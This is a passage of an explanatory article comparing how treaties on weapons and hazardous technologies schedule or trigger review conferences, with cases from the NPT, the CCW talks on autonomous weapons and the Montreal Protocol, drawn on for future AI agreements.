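# Scheduled and event-triggered treaty review for fast-moving technology

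## What is a review conference, and what sets one in motion?

A review conference is a meeting at which the parties to a treaty, the states that have joined it, assess how it is working and decide what to do about it. Treaties on weapons and hazardous technologies often provide for such meetings because negotiators write rules for the technology they know, and the technology then changes. The problem is worse for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), since the capabilities of AI systems can change a great deal within a year.

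Under a scheduled review, the parties meet at dates or intervals fixed in advance, as the parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) do every five years. An event trigger is a rule that obliges or entitles the parties to meet when a defined event occurs. A request trigger is a rule that a conference must take place when a stated number or share of the parties, called the request threshold, asks for one. The threshold can be as low as a single party, as in the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), or as high as a majority. Under each of these rules, the depositary convenes the conference. The depositary is the government or official that keeps the treaty and receives requests.

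### From preparation to final document

Much of the work happens before a conference opens. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty on civil nuclear power plants, has an unusually detailed timetable. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the convention's secretariat, describes it in *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024). Nineteen months before the meeting, the parties elect officers and divide into Country Groups. Each party submits a national report seven and a half months before the meeting. The other parties can submit written questions until four months before, and the answers are due one month before. At the meeting, the groups spend most of the first week on their members' reports, one country at a time. No officer may serve in the group that includes their own country. A final plenary adopts a summary report.

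That procedure is a peer review of what each state has done. At arms-control conferences, states also review the treaty's provisions, and they prepare differently. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, the NPT's parties have since 1995 held a ten-day preparatory meeting in each of the three years before a conference, with a fourth if they need it. Including the review conference itself, they therefore meet in at least four years out of every five.

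Richard Guthrie's daily reports in *The Third CWC Review Conference* (CBW Events, 2013) show how delegates spent their time at one review conference. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons, met in The Hague from 8 to 19 April 2013. Although a working group had already drafted a consensus paper as a starting point, the general debate, in which states read out prepared statements, ran into the third day. The 69 statements took 670 minutes. Delegates didn't begin reviewing the convention theme by theme until that afternoon, about a quarter of the way through the ten working days.

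The parties to a review conference hope to produce a final document, the agreed text that records the conference's assessment and commitments. It often follows the treaty article by article. The parties usually decide by consensus, which means they adopt a decision only if no party objects, so a single delegation can block the whole text.

### What a conference can change

The least demanding way to apply a treaty to new technology is to interpret its existing text. According to *Science and technology*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) reaffirmed at their eighth review conference in 2016 that Article I, which defines what the treaty bans, covers all relevant advances in the life sciences and other fields. A technique unknown to the negotiators in 1972 can therefore fall under the ban without any change to the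 text. This works because Article I defines the ban by purpose, covering any biological agent, whatever its origin, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Interpretation would help much less with a rule that consists of a number or a closed list.

A conference can also make political commitments. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Switzerland proposed amending the Nuclear Safety Convention's article on the design and construction of plants. In 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. The conference met in February 2015 and, according to the IAEA, unanimously adopted a declaration of principles, the Vienna Declaration. The article was not amended, but the parties undertook to reflect the principles in their national reports from the next review meeting onward, which they could do at once without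 parliamentary ratification.

The parties can also hand a problem to a smaller body. In 2022, the BWC's ninth review conference asked a working group to recommend how to set up a mechanism for assessing new science and advising the parties on it. Three years later, the group's report, which quotes that decision, was still a draft (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). At a session in December 2001, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines, both commissioned experts to study explosive remnants of war and anti-vehicle mines and widened the treaty to cover civil wars (UN News, *Countries extend treaty on conventional weapons to cover internal wars*, 2001).

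That widening was an amendment, a change to the treaty text, which normally binds only the parties that ratify it. Amendment is slow by design. Under Article VIII of the NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, any party may propose an amendment, and the depositary governments must call a conference on it if a third of the parties ask. Approval requires a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. A majority that meets the same conditions must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and even then it binds only the parties that have ratified it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, has a different rule. In the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964),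 an amendment enters into force for all parties, including those that voted against it, once it has been ratified by a majority that includes the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States.

Treaties differ on whether a review conference may consider amendments. The NPT has separate clauses for review conferences and amendment conferences. For the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (ENMOD, 1977), which restricts deliberate changes to the environment as a weapon, negotiators recorded an understanding that parties may raise amendments at a review conference, with 90 days' notice if possible.

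An adjustment is a change to a treaty's limits or schedules that binds the parties without new ratification. The standard example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Its parties can decide to tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical already listed, and the decision binds all of them, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment and another round of ratifications. This difference matters for fast-moving technology because, if new rules can only be made by amendment, an early conference may save a year or two that ratification may then use up. None of the clauses in the table below lets a review conference make adjustments.

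### Date, request, event

The review clauses of older treaties rarely rely on only one way to trigger a review. The Partial Test Ban Treaty comes closest to a pure request trigger. It has no review clause, but a third of the parties can force a conference on a proposed amendment.

Event triggers that need no request are rare. Article XXI of the CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons in Europe, contains one. *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty* (2007), a page of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, includes the text. When a party gives notice that it is withdrawing, the depositary must convene a conference to open within 21 days. The same article lets a party request a conference when a state announces that it will leave its group of parties or join the other (the treaty divided them into two, broadly NATO and the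 Warsaw Pact), but the announcement does not trigger one automatically.

Treaties commonly combine scheduled meetings with ones held on request. UNODA's *Science and Technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* says the BWC provides for a conference five years after entry into force, or earlier if a majority wants it. The Nuclear Safety Convention requires review meetings at most three years apart and allows extraordinary meetings on request. The CWC schedules reviews after the fifth and tenth years and then every five years, according to the wording reproduced in *The Conference of the States Parties* on the legal website Lewik. It also allows special sessions in between.

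Under ENMOD and the CCW, the threshold for calling a conference falls over time. A majority of ENMOD's parties can obtain a further conference after five years. After ten years without one, the depositary must ask all the parties whether they want a conference, and the support of one third of them or ten, whichever is fewer, is enough. ENMOD has 78 parties, so the number needed drops from 40 to ten. Under Article 8 of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), a conference on an amendment or a new protocol needs the agreement of a majority that includes at least eighteen parties. If ten years passed after entry into force without such a conference, any single party could ask for a general review.

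| Treaty and clause | Interval | Who may call a conference | Threshold | Deadline for opening | Does the clause name technological change? | Text in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Art. VIII(3) | First after five years; later ones at five-year intervals, on request | The parties | Majority | None | No | UNODA |
| BWC, Art. XII | One conference, after five years | The parties, if they want it earlier | Majority | None | Yes: the review "shall take into account" new developments | UNODA |
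| ENMOD, Art. VIII | First after five years; later ones at least five years apart, on request | The parties; after ten years without a conference, the depositary must poll them | Majority; in the poll, one third or ten, whichever is fewer | None; "immediate steps" after a successful poll | No; the preamble does | United Nations |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, Art. II | None | The parties, on a proposed amendment | One third | None | No | UK Foreign Office |
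| CCW, Art. 8 | None | The parties, on an amendment or new protocol; any party, if the first ten years pass without a conference | Majority of at least 18; then one | "Promptly" after majority agreement; otherwise none | No | United Nations |
| CFE Treaty, Art. XXI | First after 46 months, then every five years | A party citing exceptional circumstances; parties backing an amendment; automatic on notice of withdrawal | One; three; no request needed | 15 days; 21 days; 21 days | No | OSCE |
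| Nuclear Safety Convention, Arts. 21 and 23 | At most three years | The parties, at a meeting or on one party's written request | Majority | Six months after a written request with majority support | No | IAEA |
| CWC, Art. VIII | Within a year after the fifth and tenth years; then every five years unless the parties decide otherwise | The Conference of all members; the Executive Council; any member with support | One third, for a member's request | 30 days for a special session on request | Yes: reviews "shall take into account" relevant developments | Lewik |

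Five of the eight clauses set no number of days for opening a conference, so the pace depends on the depositary and on pressure from the parties. Clauses that mention scientific or technological change make it a subject the review must cover. No technological development, such as a new class of weapon or a measured level of performance, triggers a conference under any of these treaties.

### Where the NPT's five-year cycle comes from

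The table also shows that scheduled and triggered reviews are not always distinct. The NPT is the standard example of a treaty with scheduled reviews, but legally, every review after the first began with a request that needed the support of a majority of the parties, a high threshold. Article VIII(3) requires only one conference, in Geneva, five years after entry into force. After that, at intervals of five years, "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty may obtain" further conferences by submitting a proposal to the depositaries. UNODA's press kit, *The Eighth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2010), describes the article as providing for a review every five years. An archived US agency page, *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, is closer to the text and describes a conference every five years if a majority of the parties want one.

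In practice, this became a regular schedule. The treaty entered into force in 1970, and Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* lists conferences in 1975, 1980, 1985, 1990 and 1995. The 1995 conference also had to decide whether the treaty should continue, because Article X required a conference to do so after twenty-five years. The parties extended the treaty indefinitely, confirmed the five-yearly reviews and added the preparatory meetings, and they reaffirmed this arrangement in 2000. Because the cycle rests on habit and conference decisions, the parties can presumably loosen it in the same way, without amending the treaty. The pandemic has already delayed one conference, the tenth, from the spring of 2020 to 2022.

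Other review schedules developed in much the same way. The BWC's text provides for only one conference, and the parties must decide to hold each later one. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) opens by quoting the sixth conference's decision that the seventh should meet no later than 2011. The CCW's second conference likewise decided that the next should meet by 2006, as quoted in a later United Nations conference document. Of the eight treaties in the table, only the CFE Treaty, the Nuclear Safety Convention and the CWC have texts that schedule recurring reviews without anyone having to request them. Parties can miss even a fixed interval. The Nuclear Safety Convention allows no more than three years between review meetings, but its parties cancelled their 2020 meeting during the pandemic and held none between 2017 and March 2023.

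So the useful comparison is between rules for timing, several of which may sit in one treaty, and between the ways parties use them.

### Lag, politicization and agenda control

Three tests serve for that comparison. Lag is the time between a relevant change in the technology and a revised rule taking effect. It breaks down roughly as follows:

lag = convening delay + negotiating time + time to entry into force

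The convening delay runs from the event to the opening of the conference, and it is the only part of the overall delay that a timing rule directly controls. Under a five-year schedule, it can range from a few days to almost five years, depending on when the event happens. Under a request trigger, it includes the time that parties take to notice the event, agree that it matters and collect enough support. The CFE Treaty's 15-day period starts when the depositary receives a request, so it covers only the end of the convening delay.

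Politicization means that a conference's outcome depends on disputes other than the matter under review. Delegates bring outside disputes to almost every large meeting, so the presence of such disputes is not enough. Before the 2013 CWC conference, CBW Events listed two outside issues that might affect it: the war in Syria, with its allegations of chemical attacks, and the failure to hold a planned meeting on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Alleged chemical attacks are relevant to a chemical weapons treaty, even though Syria had not yet joined it. The Middle East meeting is a better candidate, but it would count as politicization only if it had determined what the conference could agree on.

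Treaties differ in what they let the parties discuss at a review and in who decides the agenda. The NPT provides for a review of the operation of the treaty, which allows the parties to discuss nearly anything. The CFE Treaty sets a much narrower scope for an extraordinary conference. The party that requests one must give its reason, and the conference considers the circumstances described in the request and their effect on the treaty, so the requesting party also proposes the initial agenda.

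A trigger can fail in two ways: a false trigger leads parties to hold a conference when no revision was needed, and a missed trigger leaves them without one when revision was needed. Missed triggers are harder to detect. UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* records that ENMOD's parties held review conferences in 1984 and 1992, and that fewer than ten said yes when the depositary later polled them about a third. Whether that was a missed trigger depends on whether the ban needed revising, which is difficult to judge because the third conference, which would have examined the question, never took place.

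## What have scheduled reviews achieved?

ENMOD's parties last reviewed their treaty in 1992. A fixed schedule protects against such long gaps. The parties to the NPT have held eleven review conferences since 1975, and the worst disruption was a two-year postponement. But meeting regularly matters less than whether the parties agree on anything and whether any rules change as a result. The NPT, the CCW and the Montreal Protocol all have regular meetings, but their records of reaching agreement and changing rules are very different.

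### Eleven NPT conferences

| Year | Final document | The dispute that decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Non-aligned states wanted commitments on a nuclear test ban and arms cuts; the president, Inga Thorsson of Sweden, wrote a compromise herself |
| 1980 | No | The nuclear powers' disarmament record, above all the missing test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | The test ban again; the text recorded that states disagreed |
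| 1990 | No | The test ban; Mexico held out for a firmer commitment |
| 1995 | Decisions, but no agreed review | Disarmament divided the drafters of the review; a resolution on the Middle East helped to secure the treaty's extension |
| 2000 | Yes | The United States and Iraq argued over Iraq's compliance until the last night |
| 2005 | No | Whether the disarmament commitments of 2000 still counted; Iran and the Middle East |
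| 2010 | Yes, with an action plan | A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction; the parties promised a conference on it for 2012 |
| 2015 | No | A deadline for that conference, which nobody had convened |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | A sentence about Iran |

The parties adopted a final document at four of the eleven NPT review conferences. In 1995, delegates failed to agree on a review of the previous five years, but they extended the treaty indefinitely, which is the most consequential decision any NPT conference has taken. Until 1990, the main dispute was usually about nuclear tests. Since then it has more often been about a regional conflict, and the last three conferences all failed because of such disputes.

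The 2015 dispute dated from 1995, when the United States, Britain and Russia won Arab support for the treaty's indefinite extension by sponsoring a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. After a conference on the zone promised for 2012 did not take place, Egypt and other Arab states asked for a firm date. The last draft of the 2015 document required the UN Secretary-General to convene the conference by 1 March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this requirement on the final day, and the whole document failed as a result. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, also attribute the 2015 failure to American opposition to the Middle East proposal.

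The tenth conference, delayed by the pandemic, opened in August 2022, five months after Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. The final draft expressed concern about military activity around the plant and about Ukraine's loss of control over it. Russia objected on the last day and, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), was the only state to block agreement. A conference held on time would have met before the invasion, though it might well have failed over something else. Fixing the date in advance leaves it to chance which crisis is recent when delegates meet.

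In 2026 the new crisis was Iran. The eleventh conference opened in New York in late April, two months after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran for the second time in less than a year. On the first day the US delegation objected at length to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to gain time by circulating a first draft early. He counts four versions of the text in the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Flatoff and Kimball count five, and note that the text shrank from thirteen pages to eight.

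Most of the text that was removed concerned disarmament, including the early references to no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to the expired US–Russian arms treaty and a halt in producing bomb material. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments, though they disagreed on much else. Viet also dropped a paragraph on North Korea and one on the safety of the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because Russia objected to them.

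The delegates tried to bring new technology into the text. The first draft referred to keeping nuclear weapons under human control and to reducing the risks that new technologies create for nuclear forces, such as interference with command and control. The final version omitted those references but kept a milder one to discussions of the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

One paragraph, on compliance, was still in square brackets, which mark text that has not been agreed. It ended with the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball anonymously that the US delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

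As conference president, Viet could have put the draft up for adoption and made its opponents object in public. On 22 May he decided not to, saying he wanted to stay neutral, so the parties never formally considered it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that few delegations were sorry in the final hours. Viet had cut so much from the text that many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared whether it passed.

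The United States then tried to save seven paragraphs on improving the review process by moving them into a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia and China did not, and China's delegate objected that the paragraphs were part of a package. The consensus rule also kept the next conference in 2031, because a proposal by the Netherlands and other states to hold it in 2030 found too little support.

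All three disputes were relevant to the NPT. An earlier conference had promised the Middle East meeting, Zaporizhzhia is a civil nuclear plant under international safeguards, and a review should examine whether Iran complies with the treaty. The disputes politicized the reviews because so much else depended on them. Passages on test monitoring, reporting and emerging technology were lost because two or three governments could not accept a sentence about a current war or an ally. Chatham House concludes that deadlock is almost guaranteed when states ask a consensus-based conference to take sides in such conflicts. Chatham House and Elbahtimy suspect that the 2026 text could have failed over something else even without the Iran paragraph.

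### Does a missing final document matter?

Some participants and observers reply that a final document is a poor measure of a conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after the 2026 conference that the treaty stays in force without such a document. States still have to explain themselves to the other parties. Russia's delegate maintained that the conference had fulfilled its mandate to review the treaty, although Russia had an interest in that reading.

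At the 2026 NPT review conference, 116 parties issued a joint statement on disarmament education, and the United States, Britain and France endorsed work on detecting nuclear tests of any size. Most delegations resisted an American attempt to delete support for the test-ban treaty, and the language remained in the last draft. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), which is otherwise severely critical of the conference, calls that a bright spot.

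An adopted document can overstate what a conference achieved, perhaps by as much as a missing one understates it. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including preserving and strengthening the treaty limiting missile defences, but the United States withdrew from that treaty two years later. The 2010 action plan included the Middle East conference that never met.

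Elbahtimy still rejects the reply, arguing that a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued acceptance and investment, and that three failed conferences in a row have exposed disagreement about what the NPT is for. This political judgement is hard to test, because no party has left the treaty over a failed conference.

The reply is even weaker on whether rules keep up with technology. The parties have never amended the NPT, so an agreed document is the only way a review conference can update how they interpret the treaty or what they promise under it. They last agreed on one in 2010. UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* puts the gap at sixteen years, and it will be at least twenty-one when they meet again in 2031.

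The most important technical improvement to the treaty's verification came from outside the review conferences. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party in good standing, had run a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA's board, a standing body, responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in the states that accept it. Review conferences have encouraged states to join the protocol and have been useful as a forum, but they have done little to update the rules.

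### The CCW and autonomous weapons

The CCW suits new weapons better. Its parties can add a protocol, a separate agreement on one kind of weapon that binds only the states that join it. They did so at their first review conference in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike, have proved much harder. Diplomats began informal talks in 2014. In 2016 the fifth review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025). Despite its name, the group is made up of national delegations, which work by consensus. By the sixth review conference, in December 2021, dozens of states wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the United States, Russia and India, among others, did not. The conference gave the group ten more days of meetings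 in 2022 to work on possible measures. An ordinary annual meeting in 2023 then gave it three years to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory session, the chair recounts what followed. The group met formally for thirty days over the three years. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands introduced a draft during the second session in 2024, and the delegations worked on it in the remaining sessions and many informal consultations. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in the last year of its mandate.

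The agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that the laws of war apply. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, states should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and ensure, where feasible, that the weapon can be switched off. They should also guard against bias in data and AI models, and against operators trusting the machine too much.

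The group dropped a good deal from the text to reach consensus. At the preparatory session, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded basic changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia welcomed the report but still saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) observed that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on any prohibition. The text omitted even a widely supported ban on weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict.

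The seventh review conference was due to turn these elements into a plan, but few governments seemed eager to preside over it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) notes that the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president and that finding a willing delegation had apparently been difficult. The post eventually went to the Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni.

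Thöni opened the conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and it stalled before noon. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. The objection blocked the agenda, and Thöni moved the talks behind closed doors.

The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they could not formally review the convention and its protocols, which was the conference's purpose. The Turkish outlet A News reports that Nakamitsu was disappointed by this, given the growing number of conflicts and civilian casualties. The parties did decide on future work about a weapon they had not yet regulated, but they did not carry out the five-yearly review of the rules already in force on mines and incendiary weapons.

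The decision on autonomous weapons came early on Saturday, 21 November, after the scheduled close. The group of experts received two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", in the words quoted by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Its report, due in 2028, must include a recommendation on the instrument's legal nature and on whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 sets the result beside the main proposals:

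| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft to the annual meeting of 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft to the annual meeting of 2028 | 15 days a year |
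| Mandate adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the annual meeting of 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued for a non-binding document partly because treaties lag behind technology. States can revise a non-binding document more easily as technology and military practice change, and they can apply it without waiting for ratification. But they can also disregard it more easily, and the governments that build the weapons are the most likely to do so.

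### Did the date force the agreement?

There are signs that it did. Thöni called the result a last-minute agreement, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). The talks ended after four in the morning. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and campaigners had built their plans around the conference. Three months beforehand, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) described it as an inflection point and called for a one-year negotiating mandate.

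But the parties also faced a second deadline besides the five-year review. The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and the group would have had no further work if the parties had done nothing. An annual meeting could have renewed the mandate, as one did in 2023. The expiry probably did as much as the review date to bring the delegates to a decision, although no one can separate their effects because both fell in the same week.

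The wording suggests that the decision was largely a postponement. Løvold, a campaigner who followed the talks in Geneva, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Thöni said more generally that some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that a protocol "remains a possibility", according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International, accused governments of putting off the problem for two more years.

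She is right about the legal question, but the experts' work has progressed, though very slowly. In 2022 their task was to consider possible measures, from 2024 it was to formulate elements of an instrument, and from 2027 it will be to write the instrument. The parties adopted the blinding-laser protocol in October 1995, and it took effect in July 1998. If they adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and ratified it at the same pace, it would take effect in the summer of 2031, fifteen years after they created the expert group. That is close to a best case, since any party can still block the recommendation.

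### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its own limits

The parties to the Montreal Protocol also hold scheduled reviews and have used them to change binding limits. Article 6 required them to assess their controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts on the science, environmental effects, available technology and economics. The panels then have a year to report. The parties meet annually, so they can act on a report soon after receiving it.

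Article 2 allows the parties to make adjustments. A party proposes a tighter schedule, and the secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A later amendment instead requires it to include majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the depositary notifies the parties. In practice, the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus.

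They first used the power within three years. The table shows the limits for developed countries on the five main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. The percentages are cuts from 1986 levels.

| Where and when the parties agreed | Interim cuts | Complete phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 20% from July 1993; 50% from July 1998 | None |
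| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995; 85% from 1997 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 75% from 1994 | 1996 |

The limits on halons, which firefighters used in extinguishers, tightened even faster. In 1987 the parties agreed only to freeze halon consumption from 1992. In London they agreed to halve it by 1995 and end it in 2000, with exceptions for essential uses. In Copenhagen they moved the end date forward to 1994.

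New evidence drove these changes. In March 1988 an international panel led by the US space agency NASA reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern mid-latitudes as well as over Antarctica. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. The protocol's own panels reported in 1989 that chlorine would keep building up in the atmosphere under the 1987 limits, and that industry could replace nearly all CFCs by 2000. The London meeting acted on those findings and scheduled another review for 1992, two years earlier than Article 6 required. By then the panels had found ozone losses in spring and summer, when people are more exposed to the sun.

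The London and Copenhagen meetings also provide a direct measure of how much time adjustments save, because the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at each. The London adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. The London amendment, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, took effect on 10 August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. After Copenhagen, the adjustments took ten months and the amendment almost nineteen. The adjustment procedure therefore saved about seventeen months after London and nine after Copenhagen.

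It did not make the whole process quick. The London limits became binding three years after the NASA-led panel's report of March 1988. That is the best performance of the three treaties, and conditions were favourable: there were few producers, substitutes were on the way, and developing countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them.

### How much of the difference comes from the calendar?

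Scheduled reviews gave the parties occasions to act, but the schedule explains very little about whether they used them. The NPT's parties succeeded in 2000 and 2010 and failed in 2005 and 2015, all on the same five-year cycle. The CCW's parties hold annual meetings and five-yearly conferences, much as Montreal's parties combine annual meetings with assessments every four years, yet the CCW still has no rule on autonomous weapons. Montreal's schedule did help its parties move quickly from one step to the next. With a meeting every year and a review already planned for 1992, they could tighten the CFC limits twice within the five years that NPT parties wait between conferences.

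The decision rule matters more, and the autonomous weapons talks allow an unusually close comparison. On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, called on the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. Three weeks later the CCW conference, which decides by consensus, could not agree to use the word "negotiate". The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five states that had voted no in the committee.

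However, the vote was not binding. A majority can produce a treaty without the main weapons producers, but it won't bind them. Stop Killer Robots had pointed out that 65 CCW parties could bypass the consensus rule by requesting a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. No single state could then have blocked the start of talks, but states could still have declined to join the resulting treaty.

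The NPT is another reason not to give voting rules too much credit. The rules of its conferences also allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when efforts to reach consensus fail. The parties have never used such a vote to adopt a final document, presumably because a text adopted over American or Russian objections would not change what either country does. Both the NPT conferences and the Montreal meetings have therefore worked by consensus with voting as a fallback, but with opposite results. The more important legal difference is that Montreal's parties can change a binding number without going back to their parliaments, while an NPT conference can only issue a political text.

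The treaties also differ in how they use experts. The members of Montreal's panels report findings in their own names, and governments then decide how to respond. The CCW's expert group is itself a negotiation, so a delegation can keep a conclusion it dislikes out of the report. The NPT has no standing scientific panel. Montreal's panels gave the parties a shared account of what was happening and of what industry could replace, and by when. But the panels do not by themselves explain Montreal's success, since the findings of March 1988 came from outside the treaty's schedule.

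What governments had at stake probably explains most of the difference. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a final document in 1985, despite high tension, and Chatham House attributes this to their decision to put disputes aside and strengthen the system. The 2026 review had the same treaty, cycle and consensus practice, but it produced no final document because key governments preferred having none to accepting one that conceded a point about a war.

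The Montreal Protocol's treatment of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, is a test of the same idea. Methyl bromide came under the same assessments, panels and adjustment rule as CFCs. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop using it in 2005, except for uses the parties accepted as critical. American strawberry and tomato growers had no substitute they considered adequate, and the United States sought exemptions for them. The exemptions it obtained for 2005 came to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and it needed about another decade to bring them close to zero.

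## What happened when parties could call a conference on demand?

Unlike a scheduled conference, a conference on demand takes place only if at least one government cares enough to ask for it, and the states that ask are often not the ones whose agreement the conference needs. The table covers six treaties that let parties or the depositary start the process of calling a meeting, and one crisis, over the NPT, in which the treaty gave nobody a practical way to do so.

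| Treaty and year | Who could set a meeting in motion | Who did | Days to opening | Agenda | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1991 | One third of the parties | 40 states, led by Mexico | 885 from the formal proposal | A ban on underground nuclear tests | No amendment; a vote to continue consultations |
| ENMOD, 2013 | Ten parties, in reply to the depositary's poll | Fewer than ten said yes | Never opened | General review | None |
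| CFE Treaty, 2007 | Any party | Russia | 15 from the request | NATO's enlargement and an unratified update of the treaty | No joint statement; Russia suspended the treaty |
| BWC, 2022 | Any party | Russia | 58 from the request | Alleged weapons work in Ukraine | No consensus |
| CCW, 1995–96 | Any party, after ten years without a conference | France, then other parties | 642 from the formal letter | Landmines, within a general review | A ban on blinding lasers; stricter mine rules |
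| Nuclear Safety Convention, 2012 | A majority | The parties, at a scheduled meeting | 535 from the accident | Lessons of Fukushima | New reporting guidance; a declaration in 2015 |
| NPT, 2003 | Nobody between scheduled reviews, except through an amendment proposal | Nobody | No conference | North Korea's withdrawal | None |

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1991

A third of the parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty can require its three depositaries, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union (now Russia), to hold an amendment conference, but each depositary can veto any amendment. The treaty left underground nuclear tests legal, and by the 1980s many non-nuclear states had lost patience with talks on a complete ban.

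*Unfinished Business*, a history of the test-ban negotiations from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, with the idea of using the Partial Test Ban Treaty's amendment clause. The network persuaded Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia to propose an amendment, which they submitted on 5 August 1988. A third of the parties then had to request a conference. Writing on the network's behalf in *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!*, Faille (1989) reported that requests from Tanzania and Papua New Guinea in March 1989 brought the total to 40 countries, which passed the threshold.

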